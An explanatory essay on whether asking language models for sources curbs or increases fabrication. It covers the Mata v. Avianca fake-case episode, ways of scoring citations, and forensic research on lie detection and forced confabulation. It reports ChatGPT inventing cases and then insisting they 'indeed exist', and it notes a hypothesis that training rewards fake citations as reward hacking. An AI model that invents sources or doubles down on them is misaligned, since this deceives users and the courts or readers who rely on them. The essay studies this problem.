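# Does demanding evidence from a language model reduce fabrication or produce more of it?

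## What counts as demanding evidence, and how fabrication is counted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make up facts, references and quotations. This is usually called hallucination, a term that covers any confident falsehood. Fabrication is narrower. It is content presented as a fact, source, quotation or completed action that corresponds to nothing real, whether or not there is any intent to deceive. A demand for evidence is any request that a model support a claim by citing, quoting, explaining, re-checking or answering further questions about it. For example, users ask a chatbot where it got something, developers instruct it to cite sources, and automated pipelines send its answers back to be checked. These demands may not help, because a model that can invent a fact can also invent a source for it.

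In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, made such a demand of ChatGPT. He was working on Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca, and ChatGPT had given him several precedents, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case that did not exist. Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* quotes his next question, "What is your source". ChatGPT replied that the cases "indeed exist" and could be found in the legal databases LexisNexis and Westlaw, according to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

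A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it processes the whole conversation so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on numerical weights set by training on a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A model can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but it can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a pet's birthday, from patterns. A legal citation combines a regular format with an arbitrary fact. The reference given for *Varghese*, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", lists a volume, a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model can produce that format even when it has not learned which case begins on that page.

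Asking for a source doesn't change this. Ordinary model weights contain no index linking a sentence to the documents behind it, so a model without search can't look up the source. It generates the kind of text that tends to follow such a question, given a conversation that already includes its own statement that the case is real.

A model that has only learned to predict text is a base model. Given the prompt "What is your source?", it may continue with an answer, four more questions, or the rest of an imaginary web page. Post-training teaches it to respond to requests. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, then adjust it towards answers that evaluators prefer, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one current use of reinforcement learning: training models to write out a long chain of reasoning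 before they reply. None of these steps adds the missing index, but they do add a strong tendency to comply, so a request for a source usually gets something with the form of a source. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) raises the further possibility that training rewards invented references, because an evaluator who doesn't look them up cannot tell them from real ones.

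### Timing, sources and context

Schwartz asked for evidence after ChatGPT had made its claim, but a user can also ask beforehand, by requesting an answer with two citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for citation systems. In one design the model writes the answer and its references in a single pass, and in the other a second pass adds references to a finished draft. Asking beforehand does not rule out post-rationalised citations, which are added only after the answer has settled and play no part in producing it. Even in a single pass, the model writes a sentence before the reference at its end, and may simply choose a reference that fits.

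The next difference is whether the model has anything to consult. In a closed-book setting it answers from training alone, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz. In a source-supplied setting it can cite or quote documents or search results that the user pasted in or a retrieval system fetched. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence and counts 126 approaches that use outside sources and 25 that rely on training alone. The engineering literature is therefore mostly about the source-supplied setting, which Schwartz did not have. The setting also changes how a user can check a verbatim quotation. If the document is at hand, a program can compare the quotation with it character by character. In a closed-book setting, the user has to find the book first.

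The last distinction is whether the model can see its earlier answer when the user demands evidence. In the same context, the user asks in the original conversation, and the model conditions on its earlier answer along with the rest of the text. In a fresh context, the user opens a new conversation that does not contain that answer. Pasting the old claim into a new conversation falls between the two, because the claim is present but no longer appears as the model's own. Challenges in the same context can lead to two opposite failures: doubling down, which is inventing support for a false claim, and caving, which is abandoning a true one.

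These three distinctions are independent, so there are eight combinations. "What is your source?" was a closed-book demand made after the claim, in the same context. An instruction to a search tool to cite every sentence differs from it on at least two of the three distinctions, and there is no reason to expect evidence about one to apply to the other.

### Prevention and exposure

Demanding evidence can help by making the model fabricate less (prevention) or by making its fabrications easier to detect (exposure). Schwartz's question did not prevent the fabrication, but the reply named two databases, and searching either would have shown within minutes that the case was fabricated.

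The court in *Mata v. Avianca* could not find the cases that Mata's lawyers had cited and ordered them to produce copies. They filed what purported to be the text of all but one. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that the *Varghese* opinion cited and quoted other nonexistent cases, and also cited real cases that did not support the point. The demand for copies therefore put much more fabricated text into the record than the case names alone had, but it also gave the judge pages of text to examine. The U.S. District Court's *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023) sanctioned the lawyers and their firm.

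Demanding evidence can increase fabrication and still leave readers who check with fewer undetected inventions. Suppose that without the demand, a model invents something in 10 answers out of 100, and readers catch a fifth of the inventions, missing 8. Now suppose that asking for exact references doubles the inventions to 20, but readers catch nine in ten because a reference is easy to look up. They miss only 2. If nobody checks, all 20 go undetected instead of 10.

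Comparing a model's answers to the same question can sometimes expose a fabrication without checking a source. When OpenAI's researchers asked a chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, so at least two of them had to be wrong. This method misses self-consistent errors, which are false answers that a model repeats each time someone asks.

### What the labels mean

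Studies of citations sort them into classes, and the classes depend on the checking method. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, look each reference up in two scholarly databases and score the closest record:

s = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each term runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. A citation counts as *existing* if it scores 0.85 or more, *fabricated* if it scores below 0.60 or has no candidate, and *unresolved* if it scores in between.

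Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. A good test case is a reference with a real title, the right year and the right venue, but another paper's authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, singled out references much like this one for closer inspection. The table applies the literal wording of six rules to this case. Two are Zhao and colleagues' rule and Naboulsi's. The other four come from Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026); *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers; *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational-linguistics conference papers; and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a screening of tens of millions of references.

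| Source | Rule | Real title, wrong authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Score above; 0.60 to 0.85 is unresolved | Unresolved (0.80) |
| Naser | Title 60, authors 20, year 20; below 80 counts as hallucinated | Real (exactly 80) |
| Naboulsi | Wrong year or venue is a slip; another work's authors are not | Fabricated |
| *CiteAudit* | Some source must match all essential fields | Hallucinated |
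| *HalluCitation Matters* | At least two key attributes must fail to match | Not counted |
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | Only nonexistent titles count | Not counted |

These rules are all reasonable, but fabrication rates measured under different rules are not comparable unless someone relabels the citations by a single rule.

"Unresolved" is the label most open to misreading. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a triage bucket that holds both real papers with patchy records and invented ones that happen to resemble something real. When they checked 35 unresolved citations by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained undecided. Academic indexes do not cover American case law, so Naboulsi does not count a court opinion's absence from them as evidence either way. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* finds a steady share of unmatched references in papers from before ChatGPT appeared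 in late 2022, and takes that share as the error rate of its own matching. Failure to match a citation is therefore evidence of fabrication whose strength varies, but some studies count unmatched citations as fabricated.

All of this concerns whether a source exists. A misgrounded citation is a real source cited for something it does not support, and a database lookup will not catch it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give the example of the claim that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. Citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided the matter, grounds the claim. Citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, misgrounds it, although the claim is true and the case is real. With no citation the claim is ungrounded, which they class as incomplete and not as a hallucination, because the answer asserts nothing false. They observe that a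 tool that linked *Brown v. Board of Education* to every answer would pass an existence test every time. Someone or something has to read the source to detect misgrounding, so large automated counts often leave it out.

### Per citation and per answer

Once each citation has a label, the labels can be turned into a per-citation rate or a per-answer rate, and one can rise while the other falls. The per-citation rate is the share of all citations that are false, and the per-answer rate is the share of answers with at least one false citation.

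Let each citation be false with probability p, independently of the others. It is sound with probability 1 − p, so all k citations in an answer are sound with probability (1 − p)^k, and the answer contains at least one false citation with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each citation independently has a 30% chance of being fabricated, the chance that an answer contains at least one fabricated citation is 30% with one citation, 51% with two and about 66% with three. With five citations, the number in Zhao and colleagues' basic prompt, it is 83%, even though the chance for each citation is still 30%.

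Suppose one model gives one citation per answer, false 30% of the time, and another gives three, each false 20% of the time. The second model has a lower error rate per citation, but if its errors are independent, 49% of its answers contain at least one false citation, against 30% for the first. It also gives an average of 2.4 sound citations per answer, against 0.7. The second model is therefore better for someone who will check every citation, but worse for someone who will paste the answer into a court filing without reading it.

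Treating citations as independent is a simplification, because a model with little information on a topic will probably get several references wrong together. Zhao and colleagues compute their error margins on the assumption that citations within an answer are correlated. If each answer's citations were either all sound or all false, the share of answers with at least one false citation would stay at p, however many citations each answer had. With p = 0.3 and three citations per answer, the true share is between 30% and 66%, depending on how strongly the errors cluster.

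The same divergence appears when factual claims are counted instead of citations. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing four models, o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). This is partly because the second measure counts only major errors, but o3 also made more correct claims per response, so its answers had more chances to include a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) counts both claims with an error and responses with at least one.

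### Answers that cite nothing

An answer without citations contains no false ones. Naboulsi scores an answer 1 if any citation in it is false and 0 if all of them check out or if there are none. The choice is deliberate. Abstention, which means declining to answer or to cite, for example by saying that no source is known, is what an honest respondent does when there is nothing to cite, and a measure that threw such answers away would hide it. (Eyewitness researchers have a procedure that removes the option, forced confabulation, in which witnesses must answer every question, including questions about things that never happened.)

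Measures of this kind count fabricated citations but not fabricated facts, so a score of 0 does not always mean that the model abstained. A base model that ignores the request and rambles gets a 0, and so does a fluent reply that states an invented fact without a reference. If a user then asks for a source and the model invents one, the score rises from 0 to 1, although the model had already invented the fact before it was asked.

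This matters a great deal when comparing a prompt that requests citations with one that doesn't. Suppose that under both prompts each citation has a probability p = 0.3 of being fabricated, and that the model gives three citations whenever it cites. If it cites in a fifth of its answers to the plain prompt, the per-answer rate is 0.2 × 66%, or 13%. If it always cites when asked to, the rate is 66%. This fivefold increase is a real effect, since five times as many readers get an answer with a false reference, but it comes entirely from how often the model cites.

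Switching to the per-citation rate avoids this but introduces a different distortion, because it excludes answers without citations. A model that declines 99 times and invents one reference on the hundredth has a fabrication rate of 100%. If a control prompt produces no citations, the rate is undefined. Researchers could avoid both problems by reporting how often the model cites, how many of those citations are false, and how often it says it has none. This would resemble OpenAI's scheme for factual questions, which sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions.

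## Interview questions that expose lying in people

Forensic psychologists have studied a version of this problem in people for decades. An interviewer hears a suspect's account without knowing whether it is true, and on the spot can only ask for more. A lying suspect is not much like the chatbot that misled Schwartz, because the suspect knows what really happened and is hiding it. But their experiments test which requests help separate true accounts from invented ones, and some popular requests don't help.

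For a long time, investigators tried to detect lies mostly by watching how people behaved. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. Much American police training rests on that belief. The Behavior Analysis Interview, for example, treats leg-crossing and shifting in the chair as signs of guilt. The psychologist Aldert Vrij and two colleagues tested this in the laboratory and found that liars did both less than truth tellers. Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, also describes an experiment in which observers trained to look for such signs did worse than untrained ones. Across 206 studies, people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

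Nervousness is also a poor sign of lying because innocent suspects get nervous too. According to Vrij, nobody has devised a question that makes only liars anxious. Questions that are harder or riskier for liars to answer are much easier to devise, and researchers began designing them in the mid-2000s. These questions are based on the different aims of liars and truth tellers, which Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) describe in their review *Verbal Lie Detection*. Truth tellers worry that the interviewer will not learn or believe what happened, so they tend to be forthcoming. Liars prefer to keep their stories simple because they would have to remember every extra detail in later interviews, and an investigator could check it.

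These techniques expose lies and do not prevent them. Some of them even work by getting the liar to invent more.

### Unanticipated questions

Liars guess which questions will come up and rehearse their answers, and prepared lies are harder to detect than spontaneous ones. But liars can't predict every question, so the interviewer asks some expected ones and then asks about a part of the event that few people would rehearse, such as who sat where. A truth teller can answer both kinds of question from memory, while a liar has to make up answers to the unexpected ones on the spot. The liar could say "I don't know", but this looks suspicious if anyone who was there would know. Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) tried to create the same dilemma for children aged 10 to 12 in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket...*.

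Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested the idea on pairs of people who had eaten lunch together in a restaurant and pairs who only claimed to have. Interviewers saw each person alone. They began with conventional questions about what the pair had done there, then asked where they had sat and had each person sketch the layout. The researchers could correctly classify 80% of the liars and truth tellers by how closely the two drawings matched. Using the answers to the conventional questions, they did no better than chance, presumably because the lying pairs had agreed on a story but hadn't discussed the restaurant's layout.

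Most suspects have no partner whose answers can be checked against theirs, so Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions*, compared answers to expected and unexpected questions within one interview. Participants described an upcoming trip that was either real or invented. One expected question was "What is the main purpose of your trip?", and one unexpected question asked which part of the trip had been easiest to plan. Liars gave more detail than truth tellers when answering the expected questions and less when answering the unexpected ones.

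In both experiments researchers analysed the answers afterwards, but a police officer has to judge a suspect during the interview. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) tested whether the technique helps interviewers do that. Sixty students carried out an errand on campus, collecting box files from a remote building. Another 60 read the same instructions, saw the same map and had five minutes to prepare a story that they had done it. Ten interviewers, who did not know who was lying, questioned 12 people each. Each interview began with five general questions, followed by five more that were either general, about planning the errand, or about space and time (where the boxes stood in relation to the door, for instance). The table gives the share of people the interviewers judged correctly.

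| Last five questions | Truth tellers | Liars | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% |

None of the overall figures differs reliably from chance. The 65% comes from only 40 interviews and just misses statistical significance, so the experiment doesn't rule out a real benefit from spatial questions. But it undermines the explanation for why they should work, which is that unexpected questions burden liars much more than truth tellers. In this experiment, unexpected questions burdened both groups about equally, although liars rated the interview as more demanding whatever the questions were.

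Parkhouse and Ormerod then gave transcripts of the interviews to a separate group of observers, who judged answers to the unexpected questions more accurately, particularly the spatial ones. This suggests that the answers contain some clues to lying, but that interviewers are too busy asking questions to notice them. Answers don't always contain such clues, though. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* compared people who planned to install a virus on a computer with people who planned to install a presentation program. Neither human coders nor software found any difference in how detailed or plausible their answers were.

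### Asking for details that can be checked

The verifiability approach relies on a dilemma for liars, who know that detailed stories are more convincing but that an investigator may check the details. One way to resolve this is to give plenty of detail that nobody can check. An investigator can check very little about a suspect's claim to have been alone in the kitchen, but quite a lot about a claim to have been on the number 25 bus. Details count as checkable if they involve a named companion or witness, a camera, or a trace such as a receipt or a phone call.

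In the first experiment, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher told some participants to give a completely true statement and others a completely false one, then counted the checkable and uncheckable details in each. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reports that the liars gave significantly fewer checkable details, but the two groups did not differ in uncheckable ones. So half of the prediction held, but liars don't seem to make up for the missing checkable details by adding uncheckable ones.

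*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis, pooled 28 comparisons and found the same pattern, with an effect of d = 0.49 for checkable details (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). The statistic d is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread within a group. Suppose that the number of checkable details follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread. If you pick one truth teller and one liar at random and subtract the liar's count from the truth teller's, the result averages d standard deviations. Its own spread is √2 standard deviations, because both people vary. The chance that the truth teller gave more checkable detail is therefore

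Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.49 / 1.414) ≈ 0.64

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A random truth teller gives more checkable detail than a random liar about 64% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. Usually an interviewer has only one person to judge and nobody to compare them with. The best possible cut-off on a single count would then sort about 60% of people correctly, and the two bell curves overlap by about 81%.

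The gap widens if the interviewer asks for evidence outright. The Information Protocol does this by asking people to include, where possible, details that an investigator can check. Truth tellers then add more of these details than liars do. According to Vrij and Granhag's review, another meta-analysis, covering 14 studies, found an overall effect of g = 0.42 (g is d with a small-sample correction), and 0.80 when interviewers used the protocol. An effect of 0.80 corresponds to 71% in the random-pair comparison. The protocol depends on the liar's fear that someone will check, and no such fear held ChatGPT back when it invented *Varghese*.

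The effect may be smaller in a police station. It was smaller in studies that gave participants an incentive to appear credible, which real suspects always have, but larger when the statement was the suspect's alibi. Brennen and Magnussen add that most of the studies were too small, that the inventors of the approach co-wrote many of the studies with the largest effects, and that nobody had yet tested the approach in the field.

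### Strategic use of evidence

Sometimes the interviewer already has evidence. Suppose the police have camera footage of a suspect collecting a package from a deposit box at the central station. If they open with the footage, a guilty suspect can build an innocent story around it. In a technique called the strategic use of evidence, they first ask for an account in the suspect's own words, then ask about the suspect's movements, without revealing the footage. A guilty suspect tends to leave out the station or deny having been there, while an innocent one has no reason to avoid mentioning it.

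The interviewer then discloses the evidence in steps, from vague to precise. They might first say that the police have information about a recent visit to the station, and finally that a camera filmed the suspect at the deposit box at 7.30 p.m. on 24 August. At each step a liar may revise the story to fit the new fact. The interviewer can then count contradictions between the statement and the evidence, and between earlier and later versions of the statement. Granhag and colleagues found that stepwise disclosure produced more and stronger signs of deception than going straight to the most precise version.

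Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested the technique at a Swedish police academy in 2006. Police trainees interviewed mock suspects, some of whom had stolen a wallet from a briefcase. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the other trainees. In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, all the suspects played criminals, so the experiment can't show how well the technique separates guilty people from innocent ones, but it does isolate the effect of timing. Suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it in either of two strategic ways than when they disclosed it early.

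A meta-analysis of eight studies found an effect of d = 1.06 on consistency with the evidence, or about 77% in the random-pair comparison. Brennen and Magnussen also cite a later meta-analysis by Oleszkiewicz and Watson, on when to disclose evidence, which found an effect of g = 1.72. These are the largest effects in the field, but the experiments favour the technique because the researchers make sure the interviewer has relevant evidence to withhold. Innocent participants sometimes contradict the evidence too, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt.

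### Cognitive credibility assessment

An interviewer without independent evidence has only the statement to assess. For this situation, Vrij's group combined unexpected questions with two other tactics and called this approach cognitive credibility assessment.

One of these tactics is to make the interview harder, for example by asking people to tell their story in reverse order or remember a car's number plate while they talk. Lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so the added difficulty should disrupt liars more.

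The other approach encourages people to say more. Interviewees may sketch while they talk, have a second interviewer nod and smile at them, or listen to a model statement, a very detailed account of something unrelated. Vrij, Leal and Fisher (2018), in *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, use a 734-word recording of someone describing a motor race. In most of the studies they review, liars and truth tellers expanded their accounts by similar amounts after hearing it, so the amount of detail didn't distinguish them. But truth tellers added more complications, such as a friend who was waiting at a different entrance. In a meta-analysis of their own experiments, Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) found effect sizes of 0.51 to 0.62 for complications and 0.28 to 0.45 for total details.

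How much the approach helps overall is disputed. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled the studies and reported 71% accuracy, against 56% for standard interviews. They also reported 67% accuracy for both truth tellers and liars. Since a combined rate can't be higher than both of its parts, the 71% must come from a somewhat different set of results.

*A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* (Levine, Blair and Carpenter, 2018) reanalysed the data and found a much smaller advantage. One objection was that the original analysis had combined studies in which people judged who was lying with studies in which a statistical procedure sorted statements that researchers had coded. A procedure fitted to the data will generally do better than a person listening. When the paper separated the two, accuracy was 78% for the statistical procedures and 62% for people. The paper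 also objected to "aberrant controls". A possible example is Vrij's 2008 experiment, in which observers detected lies with 60% accuracy after reverse-order interviews and 42% after ordinary ones. Nearly half of that 18-point gap comes from the control group doing worse than guessing.

Vrij, Fisher and Blank rejected these criticisms in *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, arguing that both teams had concluded that the approach brings a modest improvement. That fairly describes where the dispute ended, but a reader would be unlikely to infer a modest improvement from the headline figures of 71% against 56%.

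*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) is another meta-analysis, restricted to human judges. According to Brennen and Magnussen's summary, the judges correctly classified 62% of truth tellers and 50% of liars, so they did no better than chance on liars. Judges who knew what to look for were about 75% accurate, although there were signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

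Brimbal and colleagues (2023) then failed to replicate the reverse-order technique. Vrij and Leal (2023) replied that participants in the new study had been less motivated and that its online observers may not have been paying attention. But they were "in full agreement" that the technique is not useful for imposing mental load. They also no longer recommend the other ways of imposing mental load that they had tried on single interviewees. They still use reverse-order recall, but to help truth tellers remember more.

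### Repeat versus reconstruct

Under the repeat versus reconstruct hypothesis, a liar's story may well change less between tellings than a truth teller's, although many people assume the opposite. A truth teller who gives a second account reconstructs the event from memory, so some details drop out, others surface for the first time, and the order shifts a little. A liar remembers the previous statement and tries to repeat it.

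Suppose an honest witness mentions ten details on Monday, then on Friday repeats eight of them, forgets two and adds four new ones. A liar gives the same six details on both days. An interviewer who counts changes will find six in the honest account and none in the liar's, and will suspect the wrong person. Comparing a language model's answers fails similarly when the model repeats the same wrong answer.

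Liars can stay consistent across interviews by repeating their earlier statement. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) explains that this is why earlier studies found that inconsistency did not indicate deception. But repeating works only if the later interview asks for the same thing. When the questions made it hard to repeat the earlier statement, liars and truth tellers differed in consistency and in how often they gave evasive answers, and statistical software could classify them with high accuracy. Masip and colleagues point out that in practice a person will make the decision. Levine and colleagues found the same gap between statistics and human judgement.

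The restaurant experiment shows the equivalent effect in pairs of people. Truthful pairs agreed about equally well on expected and unexpected questions, while lying pairs agreed better on the expected ones, where they had a shared story to repeat. Consistency is therefore informative mainly on points the speakers had no chance to agree on beforehand.

### The dispute over verbal cues

Brennen and Magnussen accept that truth tellers and liars differ on average in several of these measures, but deny that this helps much in judging an individual. An investigator usually has one statement from one person about one event, and nobody can say how few checkable details would show that this suspect is lying.

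Their clearest numbers are for Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist of 19 features thought to mark true statements, which courts in several countries accept. Using an estimate of its effect from the upper end of the range, they find that a threshold that catches 95% of lies would also misclassify 75% of true statements. One that misclassifies only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. Any threshold in between would still miss many lies, misclassify many true statements, or both.

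Brennen and Magnussen advise looking for contradictions with established facts or with the person's earlier statements, and they regard strategic use of evidence as the best method because it is designed to produce such contradictions. The repeat versus reconstruct hypothesis weakens their advice about earlier statements. They acknowledge the limits of memory, but their closing claim that "a person is lying if what they say is inconsistent" with other statements or evidence is too strong, because their own review reports innocent participants contradicting the evidence.

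In their 2021 meta-analysis on complications, Vrij and his co-authors concede that nobody can say how many details a truthful person should give, because some people talk more than others and some events have more to describe. They recommend looking for signs of lying, such as explanations of why there is not much to tell, alongside signs of truth. Vrij, Leal and Fisher also recommend comparing each person's answers before and after hearing the model statement, and counting only the details added. This removes some of the variation between talkative and quiet people, but the interviewer still has to decide how much added detail is enough.

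Brennen and Magnussen restated their case in *Lie Detection* (2023) and saw little prospect of any technique approaching proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ben-Shakhar and Verschuere (2024), in *Some lie-detection may actually be of forensic use*, object that this is the wrong standard because it applies to convictions, and they can think of no country that convicts people on a lie test alone. Dutch law, for instance, requires at least two pieces of evidence, so several imperfect methods can contribute to one decision. Investigators can also use a weak cue to decide what to ask about next, such as the point where an account becomes thin.

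The second of these arguments seems to me the stronger.

 

With an effect of the size found for checkable details, the best cut-off puts about 60% of liars and about 40% of truth tellers on the low side. For an investigator who starts at 50%, a low count therefore raises the probability of a lie to about 60%. Reaching 95% would take eight independent cues of this strength, all pointing to a lie. Cues from a single statement are not independent, since a naturally terse person will score low on several at once. But a 60% suspicion is enough to justify requesting the bus company's footage.

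The two camps agree that strategic use of evidence has the strongest support. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues observe that the effects grow with the independent evidence available. They are smallest for cognitive credibility assessment, which needs none, larger for the verifiability approach, where the suspect may point to some, and largest for strategic use of evidence, where the interviewer already holds it. Another possible explanation they offer is that researchers design experiments on strategic use of evidence around the technique, while studies of cognitive credibility assessment often use ordinary trips and memorable events that may contain few complications to report. Nobody has separated the two explanations by testing all three methods on the same events. Most of the evidence for each method comes from one or two laboratories, usually those of the people who invented it.

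## Questions that make honest witnesses invent

Lie-detection techniques assume that the interviewee knows what happened. Many witnesses know only part of it and are trying to help, and if an interviewer presses them for the rest, some will give a false answer in good faith. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (Gudjonsson, 2021) uses the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman's distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. Provoked confabulation is a false memory produced in reply to a question that tests memory, and healthy people do it when their memory is weak. Spontaneous confabulation comes unprompted, and doctors usually see it in patients with brain damage. An interviewer's choice of questions mainly affects the provoked kind.

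### Forced confabulation

In the standard experiment, from 1998, Ackil and Zaragoza showed children and college students a nine-minute clip from the film *Looking for Miracles*, which included a birthday celebration, a boat trip and an altercation. An interviewer then asked about things the clip showed and things it didn't. A question of the second type might ask what a thief took when there was no theft. The researchers required one group to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, and told the other to answer only when sure.

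A week later, everyone took a memory test. For each detail, they said whether they had talked about it in the interview and whether they had seen it in the clip. The interview had required people in the forced group to guess, and they now claimed to remember seeing some of the details they had made up.

The usual explanation is that people have to infer where a memory came from. They take a memory rich in sights, sounds and feelings for something that happened, and one that mostly contains traces of their own reasoning for something they thought up. Someone who invents an answer about a thief pictures the thief, and a week later can mistake that picture for a memory of the film.

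Chrobak and Zaragoza extended the procedure to whole events. In their clip, a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, loses her balance and falls. The interviewer falsely told participants that a prank had caused the fall, and made them say who had played it and how. After one week, few participants remembered the prank as real. After eight weeks, according to the review *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023), participants claimed to have seen what they had invented nearly 50% of the time. The delay may not explain the whole increase, because the one-week test used recognition and the eight-week test used recall.

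Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, pooled 25 effects from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. The average effect was g = 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.00), or about 67% in the random-pair comparison used earlier for checkable details. But results varied so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.84 to 2.05. Age may explain some of this variation. Ackil and Zaragoza found a considerably smaller effect in students than in children. Otgaar and Howe tested two groups of children and one of adults, and found the effect only in the youngest group, aged six to eight. But the difference between children and adults was not significant across all the studies.

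The average of 0.61 also mixes two comparisons. Sixteen of the effects come from comparing forced inventions with control items, and their average is 0.87. The other nine come from comparing forced inventions with those of people who could say "I do not know" but sometimes invented an answer anyway. Here the effect is −0.36, meaning that voluntary inventions lasted better than forced ones. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that voluntary answers have more of the qualities of a real memory. Selection could produce the same result, since people who are free to say nothing will mostly volunteer inventions they already find convincing.

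This mixture affects one of the paper's main cautions. Riesthuis and colleagues found a large effect when the same people supplied both the inventions and the control items (1.12), but no significant effect when different groups did (0.32). All nine reversed comparisons are among the different-group effects and make up half of them. The weak result may therefore be due more to what the studies compared than to their design.

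They also caution, more convincingly, that a question about something that never happened contains misinformation. "What logo was on the suspect's shirt?" implies there was a logo, and decades of research show that people absorb false details from questions. The false memory could therefore come partly from the question, not only from the effort of answering it. The interviewer's reaction also matters. Witnesses who heard "That's right" after a forced guess later had more false memories, and more confidence in them, than witnesses who heard a neutral "O.K."

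### Free and forced report

Forced confabulation experiments mostly examine what happens to an invented answer afterwards. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) studied how many false answers people give when they are forced to answer. In *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts*, they gave 89 students 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who composed the "Moonlight Sonata". Half the students wrote their own answers and half chose from five options. Within each half, some had to answer every question and others could leave blanks. All the students would earn one shekel for each right answer and lose one for each wrong answer on a random sample of 15 questions.

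| Format | Blanks allowed? | Correct, as a share of all questions | Correct, as a share of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own answer | Yes | 47.8% | 76.6% |
| Own answer | No | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Multiple choice | Yes | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| Multiple choice | No | 67.0% | 67.0% |

Students who wrote their own answers and could leave blanks skipped 23.1 questions on average, and got about 29 right and 8 wrong. Students who had to answer every question also got about 29 right, but they got 31 wrong.

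However, people who withhold answers also lose some correct ones. When Koriat and Goldsmith later made the first group fill in their blanks, 14.4% of the new answers were correct. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996), the same people took a test under both rules. When they wrote their own answers, the freedom to leave blanks made their reports 64% more accurate but reduced their correct answers by 19%.

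The 1996 paper explains these results with a two-stage model. A person thinks of a best candidate answer and estimates the probability p that it is right, then gives the answer only if p passes a threshold. The threshold should depend on what an error costs. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses c, the expected gain from answering is p − c(1 − p), which is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

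The threshold is 0.5 when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, and 10/11, or 0.91, when the penalty is ten times the reward. Koriat and Goldsmith give these values as the ideal thresholds for their moderate and high incentives. They estimated that participants used about 0.61 and 0.84, so people became more cautious when the penalty was higher, though not by as much as they should have. The rule fitted 92% of participants' decisions about whether to answer.

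A threshold is useful only if the estimates of p are informative. To test this, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with "Sydney". When forced to answer, participants were right on 28% of the ordinary questions and 12% of the deceptive ones, but their average confidence was almost the same (31% and 32%). Confidence also tracked correctness less well on the deceptive questions. Among pairs of a right and a wrong answer that differed in confidence, the right answer had the higher confidence in 95% of pairs for ordinary questions but only 63% for deceptive ones (gamma rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.26).

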